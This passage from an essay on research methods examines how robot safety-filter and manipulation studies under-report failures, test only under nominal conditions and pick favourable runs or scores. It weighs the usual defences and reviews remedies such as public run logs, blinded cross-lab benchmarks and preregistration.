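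Abuelsamen also reread 25 of the 85 papers that seemed not to measure how far a robot's fingers sink into the object they hold, a common simulation error. None of the 25 had measured it, so probably at most 8 of the 85 did. An audit of safety-filter papers would need the same second reading, because violations listed separately for each obstacle layout would also not fit into a single number.

### Testing only nominal conditions

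In Abuelsamen's survey, 40 of the 113 papers report tests on objects not in the training data, and half of those used ten objects or fewer. Abuelsamen says researchers have measured robustness to deliberate perturbation, but not yet on a hand. This apparently means a real hand, since the survey also cites perturbation tests on simulated ones.

The 2021 review of safe robot learning covers research closer to safety filters. Researchers who learned uncertain models mostly tested them on abstract numerical examples, while those who used reinforcement learning to encourage safety or who certified learned controllers mostly worked in simulation. Many simulated environments were deterministic and left out variation in the robot's surroundings, so they couldn't show how a method handles such variation. Most methods also assumed direct access to measurements of the robot's state. The review is only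 indirect evidence because it is five years old and classifies experiments by type without counting how many teams perturbed the robot.

It also found that only a minority of researchers had released their code. Of the 113 robot-hand papers, 63 came with code that Abuelsamen could parse. Code sharing may have become more common, although the two surveys cover different fields.

Two simulated benchmarks that Abuelsamen cites show that nominal tests can miss large drops in performance. In The Colosseum, single perturbations cut success rates by a third to a half, and all perturbations together cut them by more than three-quarters. In Bench2Dex, the best controller under matched conditions succeeded in about half of its runs there but only a fifth under combined perturbations, where another controller did better.

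Testing only in simulation is a separate limitation, and it can understate as well as overstate a method's performance. Abuelsamen gives the example of AutoEval, an automated test station for real robot arms. On the same task, one controller succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated runs and 47 of 50 real ones.

A nominal test can also be too easy to support the claims based on it. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) tests simple policies on LIBERO and CALVIN, two simulated benchmarks for robot arms that follow written instructions. Each policy is a small network on top of a pretrained image encoder and receives its task as an ID number instead of a written instruction. The policies still scored high under the official rules, so a high score doesn't show that a model understands language. Kushwaha and Biron's position-holding task had a similar problem. The audit documents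 a weakness in the benchmarks, not concealment by the teams that used them.

Three of the four latent-filter papers described earlier include tests under at least one changed condition, so nominal-only testing is not universal among filter papers. Four papers are too few to show how common it is.

### Showing only chosen runs

Fabio Bonsignorio, who coordinated a European working group on experimental methods in robotics, wrote in Robohub's *Replicable and measureable robotics research* (2016) that there were no more excuses for "proof by video" and "it worked once in my lab". As an insider, he is a credible witness that such attitudes existed, but he was campaigning for reform and gives no figures for how common they were.

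Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) describes a significant gap between robot demonstrations and proof that the same robots can do the tasks reliably and repeatedly. Jonathan Hurst, a cofounder of Agility Robotics, told Ars Technica that a dancing humanoid can trigger more misleading assumptions than a robot arm making the same move. His remark concerns how people interpret a video and isn't evidence that anyone discarded failed takes.

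The nearest count comes from *Reporting Risks in AI-based Assistive Technology Research* (2024), a systematic review of assistive technology that uses AI. The reviewers found that 78 per cent of papers gave no example of a failure or an incorrect result, and that 74 per cent used a performance measure such as accuracy, so at least half measured performance without giving an example of a failure. The review shows that papers rarely describe failures, which is a milder fault than leaving them out of the count, because readers of a paper that reports 17 successes in 20 runs still know that the other three failed.

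Readers can allow for the selection in Nakamura and colleagues' bag tests only because the researchers disclosed it.

A team can also keep every run and choose the score afterwards. Arkhangelskiy computed four reasonable scores from the same PhAIL runs:

| Score | GR00T | OpenPI | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of objects moved within 30 s | **0.51** | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Speed relative to a human operator | 13.3% | **13.8%** | 10.5% |
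| Average time per object, with failures capped at 240 s | **77.2 s** | 77.7 s | 100.9 s |
| Chance of beating the human's time on an object | 9.5% | 10.0% | **13.4%** |

Each of the three models comes first on at least one score. The gaps between GR00T and OpenPI are within the noise. ACT leads the last row because it has more very fast successes, although it is slower on average. A developer who computed all four scores before picking one could rank any of the three models first without changing any runs. Filter developers can similarly choose between time in violation, runs with a violation and the severity of the worst violation, unless they state the main score in advance.

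### Never submitting a failed study

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish negative results in machine learning where a new method fails to beat existing ones from those where an established method does worse than expected. They think journals and conferences accept the second kind more readily. If so, a team whose own new filter fails its stress test is less likely to get that result published than a team that breaks somebody else's published filter.

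Their explanation is that reviewers use improved performance as an easy stand-in for a paper's worth, so researchers avoid projects that might produce a negative result. This argument is based on experience rather than a count of missing studies.

*Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, a survey of 11,069 researchers across science by the publisher Springer Nature, includes 1,489 who had obtained null results and thought such results important, but had never tried to share them. Of these, 69 per cent expected journals to reject the results, 52 per cent did not know which journal to try, and 32 per cent saw no incentive. Fewer feared embarrassment (16 per cent) or harm to their careers (13 per cent).

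Their pessimism may be somewhat exaggerated. Among 2,119 researchers who had submitted a paper based mainly on null results, 58 per cent said a journal had accepted their most recent one. The survey gives no acceptance rate for positive results for comparison, and people who submit may have better studies or more patience than those who don't. One group had its paper rejected by three journals before a fourth accepted it. The respondents come from every discipline, so the percentages can't be applied to robotics, but they show that many researchers keep null results to themselves.

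Selective reporting does more harm when teams make few runs. Suppose 20 teams each build a filter that fails in 10 per cent of runs, and each team tests its filter 20 times. On average, two or three teams will see no failures. If only those teams submit, readers will see two or three perfect records and learn nothing about the other filters. If each team had made 100 runs, its chance of a perfect record would be about 1 in 38,000, so almost every team would see its filter fail.

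### The usual defences

The most practical defence is that runs are expensive and crashes even more so. Abuelsamen estimates that a sound comparison of two controllers on three tasks would take 942 real runs, or about 16 hours at one minute each, before repairs and scoring. In a larger evaluation, one team and its partners at three institutions spent over 100 hours of human labour on more than 2,500 runs to compare a general-purpose controller with its rivals.

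A small laboratory with one humanoid can reasonably say that it lacks the money for many hardware tests. The cost of testing justifies doing only a few runs, but it doesn't justify leaving out how many were done. It also doesn't explain why filters tested in simulation go without disturbance sweeps, since a simulated crash breaks nothing. On hardware, a team can look for large failures even when it can't run enough tests to certify a low failure rate.

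Lack of space is a weaker excuse. Writing "18 of 20" takes about as much room as "90 per cent" and also gives the sample size. Describing every failure takes pages that a conference paper may not have, but the descriptions can go in an appendix or a data file. Abuelsamen's own survey omits most of its paper-by-paper table because it would have been longer than the argument, and offers the full version on request. However, fewer people read material outside the main text. Seo and colleagues, for example, report in an appendix that a filter raised the failure rate with one controller.

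A team may also argue that its video claims only that something is possible. This is a fair defence for a new skill, such as a robot tying a shoelace, because one success proves that the skill can be done. It suits safety filters badly, because a filter is supposed to prevent violations every time. If a filter prevents a crash in only one run out of ten, a team that films 22 takes has a 90 per cent chance of recording at least one success. A video of a filter failing is much more informative, because it refutes the claim that the filter never fails. Teams could keep their videos and state the number of takes in a caption.

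Theorists can rightly argue that a proof makes many runs unnecessary if the paper claims only the theorem. A paper that also claims the filter keeps a real robot safe needs measurements. Reporting the largest barrier loss $Y_t$ in each run beside the margin $c$ would show whether the proof's main assumption held. This takes one extra table column and uses data the robot already logs.

None of these defences accounts for the incentives. Abuelsamen points out that reviewers would have to prefer 57 matched trials on one task to 20 unmatched trials on each of five tasks, and sees no sign in the surveyed papers that they do.

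### What the remedies have produced

Of the remedies tried, public run logs have worked best so far, although few exist. PhAIL's log lets readers check the two inconsistent sets of safety-stop figures described earlier. Navasardyan and colleagues reused runs from PhAIL and other public collections to test automatic failure judges. About three-quarters of the failures in their benchmark happened without being staged. Such failures are hard to collect, so this reuse was possible only because other teams had kept and released theirs.

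Released code also lets readers check what a paper reports. Abuelsamen compared the 63 robot-hand papers that had usable code with that code and found that in eight of them a printed value differed from the one in the code. For one controller, the paper reports 32,000 simulated training environments, but the released settings specify 8,000.

A log doesn't prevent selection unless it starts before the results are known. Developers can still test privately and log only the final session, and even Arkhangelskiy analysed the runs that remained after filtering by object and model. The LIBERO audit recommends releasing outcomes for every episode, along with the starting states, random seeds, software versions and exact commands. It doesn't require another laboratory to reproduce the results bit for bit, because hardware differences alone can prevent that.

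RoboArena compares controllers across laboratories. Navasardyan and colleagues report that it has run double-blind pairwise comparisons of seven controllers at seven institutions, over 600 episodes. Abuelsamen describes hundreds of comparisons and thousands of runs, so the two accounts may cover different stages or units. Blinding and outside evaluators make it much harder for developers to choose their runs, but Abuelsamen and Arkhangelskiy note that the RoboArena team reports no confidence intervals for its rankings.

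Rankings can also attract cheating. Pertsch (2026), in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, wrote that the maintainers had seen some evidence of manipulation over several weeks, partly through reports from other roboticists, and had taken steps to protect the benchmark. This is a reason to keep checking shared benchmarks, but outsiders could flag the problem only because the benchmark was shared.

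Pairwise comparison would suit safety filters less well than manipulation skills. If two filters fail in 1 and 2 per cent of runs, 97 per cent of independent pairs end in a tie, and the better filter wins 67 per cent of the rest. Two filters that fail in 20 and 34 per cent of runs give the same 67 per cent, so a ranking based on decided pairs would not show whether either filter is safe. The organisers would also have to publish each filter's failure count.

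In ManipulationNet, a central committee verifies every submitted performance, which Navasardyan and colleagues mention as an example of how costly human judging is. Such a committee can catch a mislabelled success, but verifying a performance doesn't by itself show how many attempts came before it. The organisers would also need to fix the number of attempts in advance or have teams record all of them. The IROS drone competition avoided this problem in its simulated levels by running the submitted controllers itself, with a scoring seed that teams didn't know.

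Reporting checklists have changed practice less than their authors hoped. European roboticists set up Bonsignorio's working group in 2008, a robotics magazine devoted a special issue to reproducible research in 2015, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues published their recommended practices in 2024. Since then, slightly more robot-hand papers have stated their run counts, but the number of runs has not increased. When Abuelsamen compared 12 methods against a proposed checklist, none had every measurement on it.

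Evaluators don't always follow the advice. Abuelsamen notes that The Colosseum used one training seed and one evaluation seed for each method. The main counterexample is the Toyota study of large behaviour models, which used blind testing and nearly 2,000 real runs on nine robot stations. It shows that a well-funded laboratory can meet the standard, but not that a checklist would persuade others to do so.

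Some venues for negative results exist, but Karl and colleagues describe them as a few positive examples rather than an established part of the field. An online journal for negative results in machine learning and language processing had seen little activity in recent years. A workshop called *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* was still active, and its 2023 edition was about failures of large general-purpose models. Another workshop covers negative results in language processing. None of the three is specifically for robotics. Karl and colleagues also report that preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before the experiment, has not caught on in machine learning despite a workshop devoted to it.

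Lack of awareness is another obstacle. In *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, only 15 per cent of all respondents knew of a journal that encourages null results. Researchers who knew of some support from their institution or funder were more likely to have shared their null results, though people who already want to share may be more likely to look for support.

Preregistration would be unusually easy for a filter stress test because the plan fits in a paragraph. It would list the range of masses or floors, the number of runs at each level, the definition of a violation and the rule for scoring aborted runs. A journal could then agree to publish the result whether or not the filter failed.
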